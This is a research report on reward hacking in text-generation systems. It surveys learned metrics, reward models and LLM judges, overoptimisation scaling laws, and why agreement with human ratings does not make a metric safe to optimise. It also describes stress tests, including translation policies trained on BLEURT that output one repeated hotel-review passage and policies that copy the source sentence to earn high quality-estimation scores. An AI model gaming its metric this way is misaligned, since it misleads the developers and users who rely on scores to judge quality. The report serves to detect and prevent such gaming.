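# Detecting Reward Hacking in Text-Generating Systems Before Deployment: Methods and Open Problems

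## What does it mean for a text generator to game its metric?

Reward hacking occurs when a system raises the score used to measure success without getting better at the task, and often while getting worse. It occurs in game-playing programs and robots as well as in language models. In text generation (translation, summarisation, question answering, chat), the score usually comes from a second model, because people cannot read and grade every sentence a system produces during development. If developers train or select a generator for high scores, its text can drift towards whatever the second model mistakenly rates highly, so that the score rises but the product does not improve.

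In this report, "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, means the text-generating model. The proxy score is the score being optimised. The reference score is the best available estimate of true quality, from people or from a judge that was not used in training.

### The scorers

Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, count the short word sequences that a text shares with a reference text written by a person, so a good paraphrase can score badly. A learned metric scores text with a trained model instead. The term covers evaluation metrics, reward models and language models used as judges.

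*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) introduced a metric of the same name that takes a reference sentence and a candidate sentence and outputs one number, a prediction of the rating a person would give. The metric is a pretrained language model with one extra layer on top. Because human ratings are scarce (the 2017 training set from WMT, an annual translation competition, held 5,360 records), the team first trained the model on about 6.5 million artificial sentence pairs, made by altering Wikipedia sentences, and then on the ratings. They also worried about quality drift. As systems improve, a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to distinguish the best systems of 2019.

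COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) adds a third input, the source sentence that was translated. It was trained in two ways. One version is trained to reproduce a human score. The other is trained on ranked pairs of translations of the same sentence, and training moves the better translation closer to the source and the reference in the model's internal space.

A reward model usually works without a reference text, and its main use is to train a policy rather than to grade one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people picked the better of two summaries of the same Reddit post. The reward model learned to predict the log odds of their choice, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the policy to raise the reward model's output.

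An LLM judge needs no task-specific training. A developer prompts a general language model to grade a text or choose between two, often with a rubric, a written list of criteria that the judge checks one by one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) lists scalability and explainability as benefits of the method, but also documents biases. Most of the judges it tested favoured whichever answer came first. It also describes verbosity bias, in which a judge favours a longer answer that is no clearer or more accurate.

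All of these tools do much the same job, but two research communities build them. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) sampled up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and sorted their citations. Fewer than 10% of them crossed from one field to the other, while nearly 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to their own field. The sorting is crude because it relies on words such as "metric" or "reward" in the cited paper's title or abstract, but the gap is wide.

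Gehrmann also gives an example of a problem caused by the separation. On the hard part of a reward-model benchmark, where the task is to pick the better of two translations, a small translation metric from 2022 was right 86% of the time from English into Chinese, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. The benchmark's original evaluation had not included any such metric. From Chinese into English, the metric did much worse than GPT-4o (59% compared with 77%), so the result shows that the evaluation lacked a baseline, not that metrics are better in general.

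Evaluation metrics and reward models also differ. Evaluation metrics tend to be narrow, with definitions that other organisations can reuse, and they produce continuous scores. Reward models have to cover many tasks at once, including judging whether a refusal was right, and their benchmarks mostly test only which of several texts is better. Gehrmann wants the fields to share methods but not to merge because of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. If a developer trains a text-generating policy against a metric and then reports that metric's score, the score no longer provides the evidence it used to.

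### Where optimisation acts

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three places where pressure to raise the score can enter a system: the policy's weights, the selection among its outputs, and its prompt.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so that high-scoring texts become more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drift. In the standard formula, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give it, training maximises

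E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the score of text y for prompt x, π is the policy, π_ref is the original model, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of texts has moved from the original one. The constant β sets the price of moving.

In best-of-n selection, the model writes n candidates and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model's weights. Wahi cites a bound on the resulting drift: the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for sixteen candidates. Every text selected is one the original model could have written, but it may still contain an exploit (a feature that raises the proxy score without improving the text). If one text in a hundred contains an exploit, at least one will appear among sixteen candidates about 15% of the time, and among a hundred candidates 63% of the time. When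 the exploit raises the score enough, best-of-n selects a text containing it whenever one appears.

The third way to game a metric is to revise the prompt until the score goes up. Wahi reports that in one production system, a single prompt edit raised a judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit made the system use the judge's preferred vocabulary but did not change its precision at finding defects, which was its actual task. This is one incident in a framework paper with no new experiments on language models, so it shows that this kind of gaming can happen, but not how often.

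If a metric rewards length too much, training can make the policy wordier, selection can keep the wordiest candidate, and prompt revision can add a request for elaboration. This can happen without the policy representing the metric's weakness, let alone intending to exploit it, because the procedure keeps whatever scores high.

### True quality, bias and noise

For a definition it helps to split the score into parts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an LLM judge's score as

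J(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + B(y) + ε,

that is, true quality plus bias plus noise. The bias B gathers everything about a text that systematically earns or loses points without bearing on quality. Reward hacking occurs when, over the course of optimisation, the average of B rises while the average of r_true stays flat or falls. The same split works for any learned metric.

Noise can also inflate a score, because the highest score among many candidates is partly due to luck. If the luck comes from the grading, grading the same text again removes it on average, but does not remove bias.

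The size of a metric's error matters less than whether the error differs between texts that the policy can produce. Wahi points out that a metric which overscores every text by the same amount still ranks them all correctly, so optimising for it does no harm.

A plain summary of a newspaper article about a bridge might read: "The council will close the Mill Street bridge on 3 May for six weeks of repairs." Suppose a metric scores quality correctly on a ten-point scale, except that it doesn't check dates, and then adds a tenth of a point for every word. A policy optimized for this metric might produce: "In an important development for local residents, the council has announced that it will close the Mill Street bridge, which is a bridge on Mill Street, on 3 May for a total period of six weeks, during which time workers will carry out repairs to the bridge." The table uses invented figures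 to compare these two summaries with two others. One adds that buses will use Station Road and that pedestrians can still cross, both of which the article mentions. The other gives the wrong date, 3 June.

| Summary | Words | True quality | Error in the score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 16 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| Padded | 47 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| Two more facts | 27 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 10.7 |
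| Wrong date | 16 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 7.6 |

Only the padded summary is an example of reward hacking, because its proxy score went up while its quality went down. The wrong date is an ordinary mistake. The metric's error is largest for that summary because the metric did not detect the mistake, but the mistake did not raise the score, so optimisation should not make such mistakes more common. The summary with two more facts is a real improvement, although the metric also over-rewards its length, and it scores higher than the padded version here. But a system can keep adding filler after it runs out of useful facts, and another eleven words of padding would put the padded summary ahead if its quality fell no further.

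A detector needs more than one measurement to tell these cases apart, because the padding and the new facts both get a higher proxy score, and the padding and the wrong date both get a low reference score. Length is a poor guide on its own, although *ODIN* (2024) uses it as an indicator because policies tend to write longer responses when reward hacking happens. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the direction of the bias depends on the judge. Three of the five judges it tested favoured expanded answers, by 0.24 to 0.44 on its scale, while GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude slightly favoured shorter ones. When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was truncated, all five mostly, and correctly, preferred the longer one.

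### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy could be immune. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower expected true reward. In symbols, write J₁(π) for the average proxy score of policy π and J₂(π) for its average true reward. The pair is hackable if the set of available policies contains two, π and π′, such that

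J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

and unhackable if it contains no such two. A move from π to π′ would look like progress and be a loss.

The condition is almost impossible to meet. Over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. The simplest argument uses mixtures. Suppose one policy is best on both measures, another is worst on both, and a weighted coin decides which to follow. As the weight shifts towards the best policy, both measures rise smoothly. Any third policy ties with some mixture on the proxy and with some mixture on true reward. If those mixtures differ, any mixture between them beats the third policy on one measure and loses to it on the other, which the definition forbids. So for each policy the two mixtures must be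 the same, which means both measures rank all policies identically.

No learned metric ranks all possible policies in the same order as their true quality. Skalse and colleagues therefore conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and they recommend validating any policy trained on them before deployment.

The result is weaker for a finite list of policies, where imperfect but unhackable proxies always exist. The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because it never ranks one choice of rooms above another that is better for the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Similarly, a flawed metric may work for choosing among five finished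 translation systems but fail as a training target.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. Their definition of hackability concerns what could happen somewhere in the space of policies, and they concede that it is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the model before optimisation. A proxy is a score that correlates with true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict.

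The choice of definition affects what a detector should report. For example, a policy's reference score might rise from 60 to 75 and then fall to 70 while its proxy score keeps rising. This is not reward hacking under a definition that compares the policy with the base policy, because 70 is still above 60. Under a definition based on how bias and true quality change during training, reward hacking began at 75. The first definition is enough for a developer who only has to decide whether the new model beats the old one. A developer choosing which checkpoint to release needs the second, because an earlier checkpoint was better.

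The term also applies well beyond scored text. The review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a learned reward, passing visible test cases without solving the problem, manipulating the execution environment, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures, and it warns against pooling these into one rate. A summariser whose output goes only to a scorer has no test cases to pass or execution environment to manipulate. Exploit rates from tool-using agents, such as the 0.6% and 13.9% that the review cites for DeepSeek-V3 and its reinforcement-trained variant R1-Zero, are therefore little evidence of how often translation or summarisation systems game their metrics.

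### What a developer can examine

Before release, a developer can look for reward hacking in the metric, the generated text and the training run. Testers can probe the metric before any optimisation starts by scoring texts that differ in one respect and seeing what changes the score. In the generated text, features that are rare in the original model's output but common in the optimised model's may be exploits. The training run's proxy scores, sampled outputs and KL divergence at each step may show the onset, the step at which reward hacking begins. Best-of-n has no training run, but a developer can compare its rejected candidates with the selected ones. Prompt optimisation leaves a series of readable edits, though an edit's effect on the policy's behaviour is harder to predict than its wording suggests.

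## Why does agreement with human ratings not show that a metric is safe to optimise?

Developers usually validate a metric by asking people to rate a set of texts and checking how well the metric's scores agree with the ratings. The result is often a correlation for evaluation metrics, while for reward models it is pairwise accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines pairwise accuracy as the share of output pairs that the model puts in the same order as the true reward.

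Both numbers are averages over a fixed set of texts, so an error counts in proportion to how often it occurs in that set. Optimisation changes how often each error occurs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe how this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy against a reward model. The reward model learns from the original policy's responses. Training then moves the policy away from those responses, so the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. The test set has the same weakness. Razin and colleagues point out that the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs during policy training, so accuracy measured on other models' outputs can mislead.

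### A flaw in one response in a thousand

Suppose a metric ranks responses perfectly, except that it always gives the top score to responses with a certain feature, perhaps a particular closing phrase, which appears in one response in 1,000. About 0.2% of random pairs (1 − 0.999²) include a response with this feature, so the flaw lowers pairwise accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. If responses with the feature are of average quality, the loss is nearer 0.1 points, because they are better than the response they are paired with half the time.

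A test set of 2,000 pairs would contain about four affected pairs, or 0.2% of the total. For a metric with a more realistic accuracy of 80%, the standard error on that test is about 0.9 percentage points, so the flaw's effect would be too small to detect.

Best-of-n selection is much more sensitive to it, because a flawed response wins whenever at least one of the n candidates is flawed, which has probability 1 − 0.999^n. The table also shows the effect on true quality, assuming that quality is normally distributed and that flawed responses are of average quality. Quality is given in standard deviations above the original policy's mean, and KL divergence in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms.

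| Candidates (n) | KL divergence, at most | Chance of picking a flawed response | True quality of the pick | True quality without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 128 | 3.9 | 12% | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 4,096 | 7.3 | 98% | 0.1 | 3.6 |

This metric orders 99.9% of random pairs correctly, yet using it to pick the best of 4,096 candidates is barely better than picking at random. The true quality of the selected candidate peaks when there are around 130 to choose from.

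Reinforcement learning can amplify the same flaw. With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each text by exp(r/β), where r is the score, and rescales the results to sum to one. If every clean response scores 0, every flawed one scores 1, and 0.1% of responses are flawed before training, the ideal policy raises the flawed share to 13% at β = 0.2 and to 96% at β = 0.1.

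### The overoptimisation curves

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of those labels, then optimised against each proxy while recording the gold score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is generally much larger than the proxies because human preferences are also too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

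Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. To find the peak of the best-of-n curve, set its slope, a − 2bd, to zero. The peak is at d = a/2b, where the gain is a²/4b. The gain is back to zero at d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls more gently, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so its success there was a real prediction.

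Noise alone would not produce such a peak. If a proxy score is true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both follow normal distributions, then the expected quality of a text with score s is

E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

With equal variances, each extra point of score brings only half a point of quality, but quality still rises with the score. This effect can't explain why gold scores fell, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to out-of-distribution text, where features that used to go with quality no longer do.

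Their results also give some support to ordinary validation. They suspected that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this at n = 1,000. But all of their proxies shared an architecture and a labeller, so they may also have shared many flaws. Equal loss might be a weaker sign of equal robustness for metrics that different teams built in different ways.

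A developer cannot use the curves to set a safe limit in advance, because fitting a and b requires gold scores from the optimisation itself. The proxy score cannot replace those gold scores because, as Wahi notes, true quality may start to deteriorate while the proxy is still improving. A KL limit also does not carry over from one method to another, since reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

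*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the curves on methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the reference, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d had a similar error. The data therefore support the general pattern, in which quality rises and then falls, more strongly than they support either formula.

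Gao and colleagues had found that more preference data helped, but not by how much in any clean way. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a rule. In their model the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K reflects how far the policy may move. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and, in this model, reveal nothing about any others. About 2pM of them are relevant, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm.

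The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested this prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. For their smallest proxy, the predicted curve hardly fit better than a plain logarithm, explaining 99.2% of the variation in peak gain compared with 99.0%. The predicted curve's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The experiments only selected or reweighted responses that the original policy had already written, so the rule still needs testing on real training runs. The rule also bases the budget on the amount of data, but two metrics with equal amounts of data may have very different exploits.

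### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Accuracy is still useful, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for it. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts covering factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The team also used 113 reward models to choose among 16 candidate answers on seven other tests. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on those tests.

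Sixteen candidates is mild optimisation, though. The one-in-a-thousand flaw would affect only 1.6% of choices at n = 16, so a high correlation there is weak evidence about what happens at n = 1,000.

The benchmark was much less informative for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 different reward models. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a comparable model trained directly on the preference data averaged 60.3. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but decent-to-good ones, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, all brought the policy to about the level of the comparable model. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy because they were built from a different base model. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy used different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude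 that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for strong reinforcement learning.

Even these training results may make the reward models look better than they are. The team reported the best intermediate checkpoint of each policy, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would still get its peak score. This is a sensible way to find out how good a policy a reward model can produce, but it hides overoptimisation.

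*R-Align* (2026) gives an example of such a collapse. It compared two LLM judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which did about equally well on three benchmarks, and used each to train the same policy under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on independent tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. This is only one pair of judges, but it shows that similar accuracy does not guarantee similar safety.

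Other results suggest that the pair is not an isolated case. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily improve results on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark. In its experiments, a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses, while lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

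One could try to improve accuracy as a metric by counting some mistakes more heavily than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings don't harm training and a few even help it. Its versions of accuracy account for the harm each mistake does. They usually correlate better with the trained model's performance than plain accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

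### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while a policy learns from the gaps between them. Razin and colleagues measure those gaps by reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the current policy's responses to a prompt.

For example, a policy might be equally likely to write a bad, a fair or a good response, and two metrics might each have scores that run from 0 to 1 over all texts. Metric A scores the three responses 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. It ranks every pair correctly, but the variance of its scores is less than 0.0001. Metric B scores them 0, 1 and 0.9. It ranks one pair incorrectly, and the variance of its scores is about 0.2, some 3,000 times larger. A policy trained with metric B quickly learns to avoid the bad response, while one trained with metric A receives almost no signal.

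Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. A 3,000-fold reduction in variance therefore makes this minimum time about 14 times as long, other things being equal. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can improve true quality arbitrarily more slowly than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. This second result assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible output, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same relationship between variance and learning speed.

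The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's responses and nearly identical scores to another's, so no ranking of reward models can hold for every policy. A reward model with low variance might also pass a short trial run because the policy has barely changed.

Slow learning wastes computing time, but it is not reward hacking. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) examine the more dangerous case, in which the reward model has low error on its data but the policy trained with it has high regret. Regret is how far the policy's true reward falls short of the best attainable. They argue that the main cause is the shift in distribution during optimisation.

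Fluri and colleagues prove that a low enough expected error on test data guarantees low regret, even in the worst case. They also prove that for any fixed expected error, some realistic data distribution allows high regret. The two results are compatible because the error threshold that guarantees low regret depends on the distribution. On a scale from 0 to 1, the one-in-a-thousand flaw adds at most 0.001 to the expected error. An expected error below 0.0001 would rule out that flaw at its maximum size, but still allow an equally large flaw in one response in 100,000.

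They show that similar problems persist when training penalises drift from the original policy. This happens because the penalty for an exploit can be small. Suppose a policy learns to produce only responses with a particular flaw, which originally had probability q, and keeps the relative probabilities of those responses unchanged. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log(1/q), which is 6.9 nats for a flaw found in one response in a thousand and 13.8 for one in a million. At β = 0.05, the value that Malik and colleagues used in their main training runs, the penalties are 0.35 and 0.69. An exploit that adds a full point to the score more than offsets either penalty.

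The theorem shows what can happen, but a particular metric may be far from the worst case. A policy also has to find an exploit before training can reinforce it. In a run that samples 100,000 responses, an exploit that appears in one response in a thousand would turn up about 100 times, but one that appears in one in a million would probably never turn up unless training had already made that kind of text more common.

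### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Comparing only average scores can miss errors that matter for optimisation. Suppose two metrics agree on 990 out of 1,000 responses, and one scores the remaining ten five standard deviations too high. The mean changes by only 0.05 standard deviations, but best-of-n will choose from those ten whenever any are among its samples. Wolf and colleagues object to the usual comparison of mean proxy and gold scores because the high-reward tail affects optimisation more than its size suggests.

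They propose comparing the two distributions of scores in full. They rescale each metric's scores to mean zero and variance one, since shifting or stretching all the scores leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Then they compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

MMD² = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2·E[k(r, s)].

Here r and r′ are scores drawn from the proxy, s and s′ are scores drawn from the gold model, and k is a similarity function that equals 1 for identical scores and approaches 0 as the difference between them grows. If the two distributions are the same, a proxy score and a gold score are as similar on average as two scores from the same metric, and the MMD is zero.

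Wolf and colleagues used it to study iterated RLHF, in which developers repeatedly collect new preferences on the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and optimise again. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, testing on 2,000 unseen instructions after every 300 training steps. The gap between the average proxy score and the average gold score narrowed from round to round. The MMD shrank early in training but rose again at high KL divergence in every round, fastest in the first. The average scores therefore made the later reward models look more trustworthy than they were once the policy had moved far from the original.

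The method compares the two sets of scores without checking which response received which score, so a proxy that exactly reversed the true ranking would have an MMD of zero if the scores were spread symmetrically around the mean. The method is also poor at detecting rare flaws, despite its purpose. If two distributions differ only in a fraction q of responses, MMD² is at most 2q². For a flaw in one response in a thousand, that is 0.000002, which is too small to detect in a sample of 2,000. The MMD can reveal such a flaw only after optimisation has made it common, and only with gold scores.

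### Forecasting how much optimisation a metric can bear

Before training, a developer would like to know how far they can safely optimise a given policy against a given metric, for example that true quality will peak at 8 nats. Training a policy against the metric can reveal the limit but requires a full run. Scoring deliberately altered texts takes less compute but covers only the alterations that testers thought of.

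The nearest thing to a forecast comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They ask what a policy will do when developers change its reward model. Their method samples several responses to each prompt from the current policy and scores them with the old and new reward models. It then predicts that a feature f, such as length or the number of headings, will change by

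κ · E[Cov(f, Δr)],

where Δr is the change in score, the covariance is taken among responses to the same prompt, and κ is a constant that depends on the training method. If responses with more headings gain the most from the change, the policy will write more headings. Replacing f with the gap between proxy and gold scores gives a forecast of reward hacking itself.

The team built eight reward models with altered preferences for formatting, closing summaries and lists of resources, plus an unaltered control. They trained six starting policies with each model, for 54 runs in all, and fixed every forecast beforehand. Two of the altered models made responses grow uncontrollably long, and the team excluded them under a rule set in advance. For the other six, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in all 20 cases where its forecast had the same sign for every starting policy, and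 it explained 82% of the size of the changes after 200 steps.

Forecasts of the proxy–gold gap were accurate only for a short time. Over the first 30 steps, the predicted ranking of the altered models correlated at 0.94 with the actual one. By step 200 the ranking had reversed, though the ranking of three ordinary reward-model upgrades held. Wang and colleagues recomputed the covariance at a later checkpoint and found that some incentives had grown or changed sign.

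Rare exploits would be especially hard for this method. If a flaw appears in one of every thousand responses, its covariance with the score is only about a thousandth of the points it adds, even though training can make the flaw many times more common. The team sampled 3,200 responses from each starting policy, of which about three would contain such a flaw.

To validate a test of how far a metric can be optimised before true quality falls, researchers would need a few dozen metrics from different families, including evaluation metrics, reward models and LLM judges. They should plant known biases in some of these metrics, at frequencies from one response in 100 to one in 10,000. The test would use only the metric, samples from the original policy and a limited number of human ratings. For each pair of metric and policy, it would have to predict the KL divergence at which true quality peaks,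 and the researchers would publish the predictions before optimising anything.

They would then optimise well past the predicted peaks. Best-of-n would need only one large pool of responses per prompt, like the 8,192 that Aouad and colleagues generated, because samples for every smaller n can be drawn from it. Reinforcement learning would need separate runs with several random seeds. People would have to rate samples from before and after each peak, since a gold model may make the same mistakes as the proxy.

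A useful test would predict the peaks better than pairwise accuracy or the amount of preference data does, on families of metrics that its designers had not used to tune it. Overestimating a peak should count more heavily against the test than underestimating it, because stopping optimisation too early gives up some quality, while stopping too late can mean releasing a policy that has learned to exploit its metric. A test that worked within only one family could still help a team choose between versions of its own reward model, but the team could not use it to set an optimisation limit for a new kind of metric.

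## What does optimising against a metric reveal about it?

The most direct way to find out what a metric rewards is to optimise against it and read the result. In this stress test, developers take a policy they don't plan to release, optimise it hard against one metric, and then score its texts with metrics that weren't used in the optimisation. If all the scores rise, the texts have probably improved. If the optimised score rises while the others fall, the policy has probably found an exploit, and reading its texts will often show what the exploit is.

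Optimising against a metric can expose a flaw without testers having to guess it in advance, as they must when they use deliberately altered texts. This method found a flaw in BLEURT that few people would have guessed.

### Training translators against six metrics

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, started with ordinary translation models, which they had trained on existing translations between English and German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. They then fine-tuned each model against one metric at a time with a method called minimum risk training. The risk is the model's expected loss:

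R(θ) = Σ_(x, y) Σ_ŷ P(ŷ | x; θ) · Δ(ŷ, y).

Here x is a source sentence, y is its reference translation, ŷ is a candidate translation, and P is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to ŷ. The loss Δ is low when the metric's score is high. The inner sum should run over every possible translation, but there are too many to list, so the team used 12 candidates from beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps the most probable partial versions.

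Training lowers the risk by moving probability towards the candidates with the best scores. Suppose a model gives probability 0.3 to a candidate that scores 0.9 and probability 0.7 to one that scores 0.5. The expected score is 0.62. If training changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the expected score rises to 0.74. The calculation uses only probabilities and scores, so the expected score would rise by the same amount even if the candidate that scores 0.9 were not a translation of the source.

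The method works with any metric that outputs a number. Yan and colleagues tried six. Three, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, are trained on human ratings. The others are BLEU; BERTScore, which compares words by their representations in a pretrained language model; and BARTScore, which measures how probable a text is under a pretrained text generator. In each run, the team took the checkpoint with the highest score on the optimised metric and checked how the other scores had changed. The table gives some of the English-to-German results, as percentage changes from the scores before fine-tuning. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

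| Optimised metric | Steps to its peak | Its own score | BLEU | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 100 | +0.7% | +0.7% | +5% | +4% |
| BARTScore | 1,950 | +92% | −100% | −574% | −397% |
| BLEURT | 5,750 | +15% | −100% | −435% | −423% |
| COMET | 550 | +13% | −15% | +13% | +11% |
| UniTE (reference only) | 400 | +19% | −32% | +3% | +19% |

For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the policy trained on BLEURT produced the same German passage instead of a translation. The passage praises a hotel's location and staff and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "help-helpful"). For another 386 sentences, the policy produced a version that differed by one capital letter, so the two versions made up more than a third of its output. BLEURT scored the passage at 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was a sentence wishing the reader sunshine.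 Yan and colleagues call such texts universal translations because they score well against any reference.

A simple count of repeated sentences would have exposed the problem. The team measured the entropy of the output, which is highest when every sentence is different. The human references had an entropy of 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences (log₂ 3,003). The BLEURT policy's output had 6.58 bits, about the same as 96 sentences used equally often.

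BARTScore failed in all six translation directions. From German to English, the policy's most common output was the word "Mallorca!" repeated. With a variant of BARTScore, the policy learned universal suffixes, which it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

Yan and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is skewed data: the English–German training corpus contains many hotel reviews, so the policy was already likely to produce such sentences, and the team suspects that BLEURT scores them too generously because its own training data comes from similar sources. The second is that BARTScore gives higher scores to more probable text, and repetitions of simple words are highly probable. The second explanation follows fairly directly from BARTScore's design, but the first rests on a resemblance between the hotel passage and the corpus. Researchers could test the first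 by removing the hotel reviews from the policy's training data in one run and from BLEURT's in another. If the policy's data mattered most, a policy trained on different data might have learned another exploit, or none.

The direction of translation also mattered. Training on BLEURT sharply lowered the other metrics' scores when policies translated from English. Those scores mostly held steady or improved when policies translated into English, so a developer who had tested BLEURT only in that direction would have approved it.

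Policies trained on COMET and UniTE did not collapse in any translation direction. Training on either metric lowered BLEU, but BLEU also falls when a policy paraphrases correctly, so the drop is hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues think these metrics may be more robust. But the COMET run reached its best score after 550 steps, compared with 5,750 for BLEURT. This might mean that COMET had no serious exploit, or that the optimiser never found one. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), whom Yan and colleagues cite, found that COMET was insensitive to numbers and names. A policy that gets dates wrong can still write varied, fluent text, so checking for collapse would miss these errors.

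The test took far fewer steps than ordinary training, with 5,750 in the longest run compared with 163,000 for the original English–German model. It also led to a partial fix. When the team trained on BLEURT and BERTScore together, the repeated sentences disappeared and COMET and UniTE scores improved.

### Tests of newer metrics

These results concern small translation models and metrics published in 2022 or earlier. There still seems to be no equally systematic test of several current metrics across several language directions, though some recent work comes close.

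In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to translate into languages for which few human translations exist. They had no reference translations, so they used quality-estimation metrics, which compare a translation only with its source. These included MetricX-24, a leading quality-estimation metric at WMT in 2024, and xCOMET, a newer relative of COMET. In some language directions, reinforcement learning on such metrics produced policies that repeated the source sentence. A quality-estimation model can give a perfect score to an exact copy of the source.

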